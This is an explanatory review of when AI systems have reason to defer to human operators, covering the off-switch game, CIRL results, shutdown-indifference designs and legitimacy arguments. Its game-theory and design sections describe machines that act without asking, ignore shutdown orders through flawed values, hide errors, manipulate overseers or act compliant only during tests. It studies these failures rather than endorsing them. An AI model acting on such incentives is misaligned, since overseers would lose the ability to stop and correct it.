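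People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them. Taking the majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate, because when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is even more likely to be wrong. A grave failure in our example is a thousand times rarer than those cancerous cells. Although these were students sorting cells rather than professionals looking for AI errors, a 10% detection rate seems much more plausible than 50%.

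One remedy is to make failures seem more common. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues raised the share of cancerous cells from 20% to 50% in the images on which people got feedback, while keeping it at 20% in the real work. People then missed fewer cancerous cells. A bank could do something similar by planting known failures among the recommendations, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training overseers on cases known to be wrong. Operators who expect more failures will probably also reject more good recommendations, so the bank would have to track those errors too.

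### Accepting the machine's judgment by default

If an operator's objections usually do harm, perhaps she should stop weighing the evidence herself. Philosophers who study expertise call this position preemptionism. On this view, the judgment of a reliable authority should replace your own reasons rather than be added to them. The main argument, from track records, is that if the authority is right more often than you are, any compromise between its judgment and yours will lower your accuracy.

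Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, takes the argument seriously but rejects its conclusion for AI. A machine can be very reliable and still miss something the user knows, and its record of success may lead her to assume that it has already taken this into account. An AI system also gives her less warning than a human expert would, he argues, because it shows no hesitation or self-doubt, and often no reasoning she can follow.

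Lange proposes that people treat the output of such a system as one weighty reason among others. They would accept it by default, but withhold acceptance if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have evidence that the system plausibly didn't take into account. He thinks few current systems are reliable and transparent enough to justify even this conditional deference.

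The break-even calculation shows that the track-record argument is correct for an operator who is no more likely to object when the machine is wrong than when it is right. If her objections pick out errors well enough, she does better by keeping her own reasons, as Lange says. His account gives her the task of noticing exceptions, so it works only if she can notice them. He also expects this task to maintain her expertise. But an operator who follows his rule with a machine that is right 99.5% of the time will accept nearly everything, so she will get little practice at anything except accepting.

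An operator does not need to match the machine's skill to notice an exception. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that a technology can be a legitimate authority for a task when people understand well enough what it does and what it cannot do. Many of us rely on calculators in this way. If the bank tells her what the developers tested, even an operator far less skilled than the machine can probably recognise some cases outside its domain, such as a payment through a service that launched last week. She will not see that thieves have changed their methods in a way that makes old data misleading.

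She is unlikely to notice recurring errors while deciding individual cases, because each time the system holds an honest traveller's payment, it looks like bad luck. Finding these errors requires reviewing decisions afterwards, which works only where the truth eventually becomes known.

A disagreement between authorities is the easiest exception to notice, because a computer can flag it. Suppose the bank runs a second system that is also right 99.5% of the time. If the two err independently, they disagree on about three payments an hour, few enough for the operator to examine properly, and both are wrong on only about one payment in 40,000. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, half of the first system's errors pass without disagreement. When the systems disagree, the operator still has to work out which is right, and if she is much less capable than both, she may do little better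 than chance on a hard case.

She has the best chance of contributing something of her own when she has evidence the machine didn't consider. If a customer tells her on the telephone that he is buying a boat, for example, she knows a reason for the payment that may not be in any database. To use it well, she has to know whether the system had it. Wrongly assuming that it did makes her drop a good reason for overruling the system, which is Lange's worry, while the opposite mistake makes her count the same evidence twice. A list of what the system used in each case would tell her, if she had time to read it.

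## Game theory: whether a better-informed machine has reason to defer

The operator of a fraud system may know that a customer's payment is for a boat, but she can release it only if the system lets her. If the system can act by itself, it might hold the payment anyway, and her better evidence would make no difference. Computer scientists have used game theory to work out when a machine would have reason to leave the decision to the human. Most of their models assume that the machine has the same goals as the human and picks the option with the highest expected payoff for her. This is the most favourable case for human authority, so if such a machine sometimes bypasses her, shared goals are not enough to protect that authority.

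### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides the basic model. It addresses the worry that a machine with almost any goal will avoid shutdown because, as co-author Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

In the game, a machine considers a single action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Both receive the same payoff, which is the action's value to the human if it happens and zero if it doesn't. The human knows this value, while the machine knows only how likely the various values are.

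Suppose the fraud system finds accounts with an unusual pattern and estimates a 0.9 probability that the bank wants them frozen. A freeze is worth +10 if the bank wants it and −50 if it doesn't. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Waiting for an operator who never errs has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, because she allows the freeze only if the bank wants it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human's decision is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the machine believes, and is strictly better if the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The result depends on the human allowing the action only when it is good for her and stopping it only when it is bad. A machine has no such reason to let lightning switch it off, since lightning strikes regardless of whether the action is good.

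A real operator makes mistakes. If she errs with probability ε in either direction, waiting is worth 9 − 14ε, which beats acting only while ε is below 5/14, or about 36%. That limit falls quickly as the machine becomes more certain:

| Machine's confidence that the freeze is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect operator | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
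| 90% | 4 | 9 | 36% |
| 99% | 9.4 | 9.9 | 4.8% |
| 99.9% | 9.94 | 9.99 | 0.5% |

The machine thus applies the break-even test for a veto itself and waits for the operator exactly when it estimates that her veto prevents more loss than it causes. If her oversight erodes until she approves everything unread, she never stops a bad action, so the machine gains nothing by waiting for her, and the slightest delay would make acting alone the better choice.

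People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues include this in their model. In the example, the 90% machine would then wait even for an operator who stops 44% of good freezes, because she would miss only 22% of bad ones. For the 99% machine, the limit on wrongly stopped freezes stays at about 5%.

They also derive a formula for the case in which the machine's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

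Incentive to wait = σ²R − |μ|C

R measures how strongly the human's approval rises with the action's true value, and C is the probability that she overrides the machine's best guess. The second term is the loss the machine would expect if her overrulings were unrelated to that value. The machine has reason to defer only if the first term exceeds this loss, and the first term vanishes as the machine's uncertainty, σ, shrinks towards zero. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) extended the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and found that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics.

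Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the limit with a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't. As the capability gap between machine and operator grows, an adult operator's position becomes more like the toddler's.

A designer could try to prevent this by making the machine less certain than its evidence warrants, but this lowers the expected payoff. If the operator errs 20% of the time, making the 99% machine behave as if it were 90% sure loses about 1.6 per decision, because it waits (worth 7.8) when it should act (worth 9.4). In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the loss grew more steeply when the machine had more actions to choose from.

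### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and give each side its own information. They still assume that the human is rational, that both sides have the same payoff, and that asking the human does not reduce it.

In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The machine has obtained code to do the job, and only the machine knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth zero:

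| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the machine always waits. A user with version 1.0 faces an average payoff of −1 and refuses, while a user with version 2.0 faces an average of +2 and agrees. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The user and the machine do better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and waits for her decision only with modern code. She still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, but the pair also gets the +3 for legacy code on the old system. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the highest available. So even with a perfectly rational user, the best policy has the machine act without asking her half the time, including one case in four where she would have been right to stop it.

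Waiting also gives her information here, because she can infer from a request that the code is modern. If the machine could tell her which code it had, it could always wait, and she would choose correctly every time, for a payoff of 2.

Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows at least everything the machine knows, there is a best policy in which the machine always waits for her decision. If the machine knows at least everything the human knows, there is a best policy in which it never waits. Communication can have the same effect. A machine that can tell the human everything it has observed can always defer, but if the human can tell the machine everything she has observed, it never needs to. A bank that feeds its operators' telephone calls into the fraud system is moving towards the second case.

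It might seem that informing the human would at least move the crew the other way, but between these extremes it can have the opposite effect. Garber and colleagues show this with a second version of the file-deletion game, in which three system versions and two types of code are equally likely:

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

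If the user sees only the first digit of her version number, the best policy is for the machine always to wait and for her to agree only on version 2.0, for a payoff of 1. If she sees the full number and the machine still always waits, she agrees on versions 1.1 and 2.0, and the payoff rises to 7/6. The machine can raise it to 4/3 by running type A code without asking and waiting only with type B, because she then knows that a request means type B and refuses only on version 1.0. The machine then asks her half as often as before, even though she is better informed.

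Limited communication can have a similar effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the machine one additional message takes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. In other games the effect reverses, and the machine waits less after it loses information or after the human loses some of her ability to send messages. The paper proves that such games exist but leaves open how often they arise in practice.

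Most of these results still hold when the human ignores what a request implies about the machine's information, as many busy operators presumably do. Giving such a human better information can even lower the shared payoff, so a machine that chose what to show her could have reason to show her less. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent withholds information to get its own way, whereas this machine would withhold it for her benefit.

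Garber and colleagues argue that she may have reason to object to being bypassed even when it raises her payoff in the model, because that payoff may not capture everything she cares about. It might leave out the value she places on deciding, or a harm nobody thought to include.

### Learning from orders, and learning the wrong thing

The machine in the off-switch game starts with a given uncertainty about what the human wants. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) instead let the machine learn this from a series of orders, each of which it may obey or ignore. They prove that a machine with a correct model of the human does at least as well by acting on its best estimate of her preferences as by always obeying, which is equally good only if she never errs.

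In the simulations, the machine obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only correct orders. When the human was less reliable, the machine learned more slowly but eventually gained more from disobeying. A machine can therefore become less deferential just because it has observed the human for longer, even if its skill at the task stays the same.

When the machine's model left out something the human cared about, the machine obeyed too little and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the machine obey more, and it still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. They also propose a trial period in which the machine obeys while checking whether the human's orders fit its model. If they don't, it keeps obeying. In their simulations, a trial of ten orders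 improved the results of machines whose models lacked features.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how an error in how a machine calculates value can make it ignore an instruction to shut down. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game.) The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences. But in 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the machine calculate the risky action as worth either 2 or 54. The risky action then looks better whatever the human prefers, so nothing she says can change the machine's choice.

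This machine is still uncertain about her preferences, but its uncertainty leaves out the possibility that matters. Her preferences make the risky action a disaster half the time, so the machine causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases. This lowers the expected payoff by 2.5, and since she can never gain more than 2, none of her strategies has a positive expected value. If the designers hard-code the machine to obey the shutdown instruction, she can achieve an expected payoff of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can avoid the situation in which the button works, it does, and the expected payoff is negative again.

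The trial period doesn't catch every such error either. Carey describes a machine that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts her orders perfectly during the trial, then performs the bad action every time afterwards. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify, so that shutdown works even when the rest of the system is wrong.

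### Questions that cost time

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) tests other assumptions behind the off-switch result. In a 100-round game, a machine told to "shut off" after its first proposal learns that the proposal was bad, but it can stay on and suggest something else. Giving the human a separate "wait" instruction mostly solves this, because the human no longer has to use "shut off" to reject a single proposal.

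The burden of asking is harder to remove, because someone has to read each proposal and think about it while the machine stands idle. In the freezing example, if asking carries no penalty, an operator who errs 5% of the time is worth asking until the machine is about 99% sure. With a penalty of 1 per question, the machine stops asking at about 97%. Freedman and Gleave compare a machine that always asks to a household robot that requests permission before it picks up a mug or touches a cushion.

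They suggest that humans might judge long plans more accurately if the machine split them into small steps, though this would mean more questions. One reader of their post objected that small steps may be no easier to judge, since nobody can tell what a string of bits sent over the internet will do.

A machine that no longer asks for approval may still stop when told to. Freedman and Gleave note that the machines in their examples mostly pause or act cautiously rather than carry out a plan the human has rejected. If a machine acts without asking but stops when told, its operator has a veto instead of approval before action. She keeps final authority only if she notices what the machine is doing in time to stop it.

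### A machine that has learned all it can

The best-known objection to basing deference on uncertainty comes from *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. A machine that defers because it is uncertain about its goal does better still by observing people until it has learned everything they can teach it about that goal, and then it has no further reason to defer.

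The freezing example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the operator is right 80% of the time and the machine starts out 90% sure that the bank wants such accounts frozen. It asks her, because a refusal would lower its confidence to 69%, where a freeze has a negative expected value. She approves, and its confidence rises to 97%. When another account of the same kind turns up, a refusal would only take its confidence back to 90%, where freezing is worth 4. The machine will freeze the account whatever she says, so it has no reason to ask. (This assumes that her errors are independent.)

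*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) attributes the objection to MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research organisation, which raised it in response to Russell's group at Berkeley. The post gives the example of a machine that is sure people want a universe full of paperclips and unsure only about the colour. The machine might ask about the colour, but the answer would not stop it from making the paperclips.

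Some defenders of the approach see nothing wrong with deference ending. They argue that a machine that has correctly learned what people want will serve them at least as well without correction. The argument is sound if the machine started with a good model of people, but critics want an off switch mainly because they expect the model to be wrong somewhere. In Carey's example, more evidence about the human's preferences would not have helped. The two sides therefore disagree less about how a machine should learn than about whether anyone can specify its starting assumptions well enough.

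Another reply is that a machine may never learn what people want by watching them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that a machine's confidence in the true goal can be limited when the same human action would be best under two different goals. If exactly the same actions are best under both goals, a machine that gives the true one a 10% chance will stay at 10%, however well the human acts. This can leave a cautious machine with a reason to ask, but it also means that a machine with the wrong goal may never find evidence against it in what people do.

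The machine might also know what people want but lack facts that they have. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this point, and it means the operator with news of the boat would still have a role. But they warn that their result assumes the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about its goal. A machine with other sources might do better to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

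Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers a machine that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in having its errors corrected. For such a machine, a human veto is only a risk of being stopped, and reducing that risk helps with almost any goal. If its goal is human welfare, it has no reason to kill people, but it may have reason to influence the few who hold the veto or to make itself indispensable to them. The harm to those few counts for little in a sum over the whole population. Under Clark's assumptions, if controlling the overseers gains the machine 1% of its goal, at least 1% of the population must hold the veto before that harm deters it. A machine uncertain about its goal prefers to leave the veto in place, provided the humans are rational enough. Clark acknowledges that researchers dispute how common settled goals are in practice.

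### What keeps the operator worth asking

These results support the conclusion that deference based on the human's better knowledge weakens as the capability gap grows. The conclusion assumes that the machine defers only when it expects a better result from doing so. It also assumes that the gap grows in knowledge of what people want and of the facts only they have. A machine that only gets faster at searching records has as much reason as before to ask about the bank's priorities. A third assumption is that the operator's judgment doesn't improve fast enough to keep up. Most of these models also treat her preferences as fixed. If the bank's priorities changed often, the machine would keep having something to learn.

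Higher stakes can give a machine reason to defer even when it is more certain. In the freezing example, the 99.9% machine would accept a human error rate of 36%, as the 90% machine does, if the loss from a bad freeze were 5,550 instead of 50. More capable machines will probably make some decisions with possible losses on that scale, where asking a fallible person can still be worthwhile. But the machine has to recognise the possible loss, and Carey's faulty machine calculated its disaster as a gain.

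None of this is evidence of how existing AI systems behave; researchers have to test them to find out. Deference also doesn't have to depend on who knows more. For example, Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks deference above the machine's task, so greater confidence about the task would not by itself be a reason to stop deferring.

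## Designs for a machine that accepts being overruled

The machines in the off-switch game defer because they expect the operator to know something they don't, and they stop deferring once they are confident enough that she is wrong. Several designs are meant to give a machine another reason to defer even then.

### Indifference to shutdown

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The AI would have reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Armstrong proposed removing that motive by making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off.

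In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues worked out the idea for a machine with a shutdown button. They wanted the machine to shut down when someone presses the button, to do nothing to prevent or provoke a press, to build only helpers that also obey the button, and otherwise to pursue its normal goal.

Giving the machine a fixed score for shutting down doesn't work. Suppose the fraud system scores 10 for an hour of normal work and 4 for shutting down when told, and the operator has a 20% chance of pressing the button. Its expected score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. If hiding an error loses it 1 point but ensures that she won't press the button, its expected score is 9, so it hides the error. If shutting down scores 20 instead, its expected score is 12 for working normally and 20 for behaving badly enough to make her press the button, so it behaves badly.

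Soares and colleagues therefore add a correction to the shutdown score, which the machine recalculates for each action it considers:

Correction = E[normal score | no press] − E[shutdown score | press]

Each action is now worth the same whether or not she presses. In the example, the expected value is 10 if the system is honest and 9 if it hides the error. Soares and colleagues prove that such a machine shuts down when told and won't sacrifice any expected value to change the chance that she presses.

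They also show two ways it goes wrong. One is that the machine has no reason to make its helpers obey the button, because the correction compensates it for any loss in the shutdown case. If it writes a program to freeze accounts, and making that program respond to a shutdown order would delay the work by a second, it will skip that step, however much damage the program could do after a shutdown.

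The other failure is that the machine can gain by getting itself shut down. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Its expected score is 5 if it just watches, but 10 if it builds a small arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only after heads, which scores 10, and the correction gives the machine the same score when it is shut down. A fraud system built this way would have reason to get itself shut down whenever an hour went badly. If it couldn't reach the button, it might do something alarming enough to make the operator press it.

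Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe Taylor's fix, causal indifference. The machine plans for both an order to stop and an order to continue, but calculates as if its actions could not affect which order it gets. It then gains nothing from the arm and has reason to build helpers that stop when ordered. It still has no reason to keep the operator properly informed, so she may never give the order to stop.

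*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes a machine whose goal is its own shutdown. If it escaped human control, it would switch itself off rather than harm anyone. Soares and colleagues had warned that such a machine would manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein considers this problem less serious than they do.

None of these designs specifies what shutting down means. Soares and colleagues ask whether a machine halfway through constructing a building should drop its controls at once, which might endanger people nearby, or spend days taking the building apart.

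### What control over shutdown requires

Carey and Everitt set three conditions. *Obedience* means that the machine, along with any helpers it has built, shuts down whenever the operator asks. *Vigilance* means that the operator asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, continuing has a worse expected result than shutting down. *Caution* means that shutting the machine down does no harm on average, so it hasn't protected itself by becoming indispensable.

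If all three conditions hold, the machine does no net harm. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the human asks the machine to stop and it does, so the result is at least as good as an immediate shutdown. Caution ensures that a shutdown is harmless on average.

A machine can also produce good results without leaving its user in control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she asks, so it still stops whenever stopping is best for her. But if she changes her mind and simply wants the chatbot to obey, it leaves her worse off than if it had shut down. They prove that the chatbot's obedience and the user's vigilance together are exactly what protects her against such a change, provided it doesn't make her less vigilant.

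Vigilance is the hardest condition to meet because it has to hold with certainty and depends on the operator as much as on the machine. The fraud desk operator with twelve seconds per payment doesn't meet it. The conditions also permit some manipulation. For example, a machine could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as the total effect was good.

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that pursues the task subject to these conditions, but it needs the operator's true values as an input to check vigilance and caution. They concede that designers who knew those values could build a machine to pursue them directly and would need her instructions much less.

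### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi's design, which doesn't require the machine to know the human's values, gives it five separate goals in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, sending only true messages, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The goals' weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a failure to defer.

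For example, suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, and the weights are 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1. A machine that acts without waiting scores −1 instead of +1 on deference, which lowers its total by 86 points. Acting could gain it at most 44 points for truthfulness, 21 for reversibility and 20 for the task, or 85 in all. The machine therefore waits even if it is certain that the operator will wrongly refuse. Nayebi proves this for a single decision, no matter how information is divided between machine and human, so the odd cases that Garber and colleagues found do not arise.

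In practice, the machine would have to learn these scores from data. Suppose that, with the weights above, its learned total is never off by more than 0.02 and its plan falls short of the best one by 0.02. Nayebi's formula then guarantees only that the chance of failure is at most 23%. Larger weights would lower that limit if the errors didn't grow with them. But testing can't establish that an error stays that small in every possible situation.

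Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds, but the required margins, as the paper defines them, can exist only if the machine values each round less than an eleventh as much as the one before. The result therefore covers only machines that hardly plan ahead, which leaves out most of the machines that people worry might refuse.

The truthfulness goal also has a gap. A machine can get a perfect truthfulness score by sending no messages, or by leaving out the one fact that would make the operator refuse. Soares and colleagues objected to penalties for deception on similar grounds, arguing that a machine with a motive to manipulate would search for a method the penalty doesn't cover. They compared such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element. Nayebi's machine may have less of a motive to manipulate, because it can't gain by acting alone, but it still does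 better at its task when the operator approves.

Even a perfect version would need a good operator. Nayebi proves that a machine can defer to a human and still do more harm than good, and rules this out by assuming the human is vigilant. The machine also always waits, so it sends every decision to the operator. On the fraud desk, that would mean 300 decisions an hour.

An attacker or a faulty update could also change the machine's goals. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary modified machine will ever break the rules, though checking its behavior over a limited number of steps is feasible.

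### Correction as the only goal

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes a machine whose only goal is to empower a designated person, the principal, to guide, correct and control it. The machine has no separate goal of completing tasks. It draws pictures of cats when the principal asks because ignoring her orders would reduce her power to correct it. It protects itself only to remain available as her tool, so it has no reason to resist when she shuts it down.

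The paper suggests that this goal may reinforce itself. A machine that roughly has it would try to get better at empowering its principal, and so would help her fix its remaining flaws. The paper offers no results to test this hypothesis, but its research plan includes training models of different sizes and checking whether the disposition survives as they become more capable.

In one training example that Potham and Harms propose, the principal orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the machine refuses and offers accurate history. They count this as a failure because the machine is pursuing something other than the principal's power over it. They also count it as a failure when a machine told to throw away all the food in a pantry gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. To prevent abuse, they call for certified principals, audits, and technical limits on some harmful actions whatever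 the principal orders. Those limits would presumably have to work from outside the machine, since giving it a second goal would abandon the single-goal design.

### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, leave the machine's original goals alone and add a layer that decides when it should ask. At each step, the machine chooses to act or ask, and at the same moment the person chooses to trust or oversee:

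| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Machine acts | Its action goes ahead | Its action goes ahead |
| Machine asks | Its action goes ahead | The person may replace the action or shut the machine down |

The main guarantee is that if the machine gains by acting instead of asking at some step, the person doesn't lose by it. This requires a game in which a single shared quantity rises or falls by exactly as much as either player gains or loses by changing strategy. The person's payoff may also contain a part that depends only on the machine's behaviour, and the guarantee requires that this part not fall when the machine stops asking, which is called the ask-burden assumption.

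The assumption excludes anyone who gets a benefit from being consulted that the shared quantity doesn't include. An operator might stay skilled because the machine consults her, or she might value being the one who decides. If so, the machine could gain by acting alone while she lost.

The easiest way to meet both conditions is to give the person and the machine identical payoffs, but then the guarantee is trivial, since whatever benefits one benefits the other. Overman and Bayati also cover roughly shared payoffs. If each side's payoff can differ from a common one by up to κ per step, and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, the person loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the limit is 40, which equals forty steps at the maximum payoff if that maximum is 1.

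In the main experiment, one language model learned the machine's role and another the overseer's, using 144 scenarios of office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The machine model learned to ask at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. The training penalised both models for violations at steps that the designers had marked as risky. The experiment shows that two models can learn to coordinate on such steps, but it doesn't test whether people would oversee them.

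The top row of the table matters most for final authority. When the machine acts, the person can't stop it, even if she is watching. Overman and Bayati chose this to isolate the machine's incentive to ask, but it means the machine decides when the person has a say.

### What developers tell their models

AI companies also write down norms about correction and train their models on them. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models generally ranks not undermining human oversight above Claude's other values, including its broader ethics. Claude may disagree, propose alternatives, ask for further authorisation, or decline to take part as a conscientious objector. It may not deceive people, sabotage work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist shutdown or retraining. Anthropic accepts that this rules out resistance even when resisting would be right, because people can't yet verify an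 AI's motives and reasoning well enough.

OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's rules above developers' instructions and developers' above users'. It forbids models from pursuing self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals in themselves. Under the spec, a model should point out when a request seems to work against what the user wants, then respect the user's decision. Both companies revise these documents, which describe intended behaviour and are not evidence that training achieves it.

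The difference between objecting and resisting is fairly clear on the fraud desk. Suppose the operator orders the system to release a payment that it rates as fraudulent. The system objects openly if it explains its rating, asks for a manager's confirmation, or declines and leaves her to release the payment by hand. It resists if it agrees and then holds the money through another account. An open objection informs her and leaves her decision in force. But if only the system can release payments, declining blocks her as effectively as resisting would, so a right to decline is compatible with her authority only if she can release the payment another way.

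### The argument from unverifiable values

The main argument for building machines this way depends on two unknowns, whether the machine's values are good and whether it defers:

| | Machine defers | Machine does not defer |
|---|---|---|
| Good values | People lose something when they wrongly overrule it | People get the best result, by luck |
| Bad values | People can stop and correct it | The harm continues |

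People can't yet tell which row they are in, so they should want deference in both if it loses little in the top row and prevents a great deal of harm in the bottom one.

Whether it does is partly a matter of numbers. Let q be the probability that the machine's values are good, c the cost of deference if they are, L the harm a machine with bad values would do if nobody stopped it, and s the chance that the operator notices and stops it in time. Deference pays if:

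(1 − q)sL > qc

If q is 99% and s is 50%, L has to be more than 198 times c. That seems plausible for a machine that runs a power grid, but much less plausible for one that sorts holiday photographs.

One objection is that deference becomes harder to justify as the capability gap grows. As the machine improves, more of the operator's overrulings are mistakes, so c rises. L probably rises too, since a more capable machine can do more damage. But s is likely to fall, because she finds it harder to tell when something is wrong. If c and L both grow tenfold while s drops from 50% to 5%, L must be 1,980 times c to justify deference, instead of 198 times, yet the actual ratio of L to c hasn't changed. The objection is therefore strong where the operator has stopped noticing anything. Designers can reduce c by having the machine defer only to orders to stop, rather than wait for approval of every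 step. The argument supports deference only while people can't verify the machine's values, because better verification would raise q, and a high enough q would favour letting the machine act.

The table also assumes that the people have good values. An operator might give harmful orders, and Carey and Everitt accept that designers must limit user control in such cases. A right to decline handles many of these cases, because a machine that won't write a pamphlet takes no power away from anyone. Orders to stop are harder to handle. If the fraud desk operator is working with the thieves, she can tell the system to stop holding their payments, and a deferential system will comply. A system that could judge which orders to stop were honest could also ignore honest ones, so the safeguard has to come from other people, such as a second employee who must confirm the order.

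The most serious objection is that nobody has verified the disposition to defer either. A training mistake that gives a machine bad values may also leave it only appearing to defer. Soares and colleagues describe a machine that behaves as its programmers intended until it is powerful enough to escape correction. If a machine with bad values has only a 20% chance of really deferring, the required ratio in the example rises from 198 to 990.

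A machine's deference is easier to test than its values. Carey and Everitt define obedience by what the machine does, so a tester can press the stop button and see whether the machine stops, without knowing how it works internally. But a machine that recognises the test might stop during it and not in later use. Tests can therefore raise confidence in deference, but switches and access limits that work without the machine's cooperation are still needed.

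### The argument from legitimacy

All of this treats human authority as insurance, which would no longer be needed if people could verify that a machine was both wise and good. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gives a reason for human authority that might still apply in that case. Rost considers a superintelligent system with limited powers in government and assumes that the system at least tries to fulfil its mandate.

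The argument starts from what the philosopher David Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy, the mistake of thinking that knowing better gives someone the right to rule. Rost then draws on two accounts of what does give that right. John Rawls holds that citizens must be able to assess the reasons for the power over them. Better tools might reveal a machine's reasoning if it is merely hidden, but full access won't help if human minds can't follow it. Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it.

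Pettit's standard is a problem for every design in this section that relies on the machine's own disposition, because a machine that chooses not to resist still has the capacity to do so. Rost notes that a correctable superintelligence accepts limits it could overcome, and compares it to a Roman dictator. Cincinnatus gave up his powers after sixteen days, but he lived among people who could have punished him for keeping them.

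Critics can reply that institutions earn legitimacy through results, so a machine that reliably governs better has earned it. Rost calls this the strongest case for machine authority. He answers that people need an independent way to judge the results, and if the gap in ability is large enough, only the machine may be able to tell whether the measures of success capture what people value. His answer is persuasive for broad policy questions but weaker for fraud, where customers eventually report most of the thefts.

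Another criticism is that the argument is circular, because it applies standards from democratic theory to a machine defined as beyond human understanding. Rost replies that the standards are not rigged, because they give mixed verdicts on existing institutions such as central banks. That shows the standards can produce different results, but the failure on public reasons still follows almost directly from how he defines the machine. He accepts that if the machine's reasoning were merely hidden, this failure would become an engineering problem.

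The argument applies more to some crews than others. A bank may organise its fraud desk largely as it likes, but a court exercises power over people who can't go elsewhere. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, but required warnings about its limits. Rost reads the case as allowing the program to inform a sentence but not determine it. That distinction holds as long as judges can still form their own view. If a judge signs a recommendation whose reasoning she can't follow, the defendant gets no better reason for the sentence than if the program had decided it.

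## Experiments with people: whether they overrule the machine when they should

Even when a machine always stops when told, its operator has to know when to stop it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people alone, an AI alone, and the two together performed a task. In more than 95% of the crews, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

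### Crews compared with their better partner

The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy, error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a single scale, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the average score is 2.3 points lower.

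Across 370 results, crews did worse on average than whichever partner did better alone (95% confidence interval for g −0.39 to −0.07). They did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but an organisation that cared only about the score would usually have done better to let the stronger partner work alone.

Crews beat both partners when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when it was better than the people (g = −0.54).

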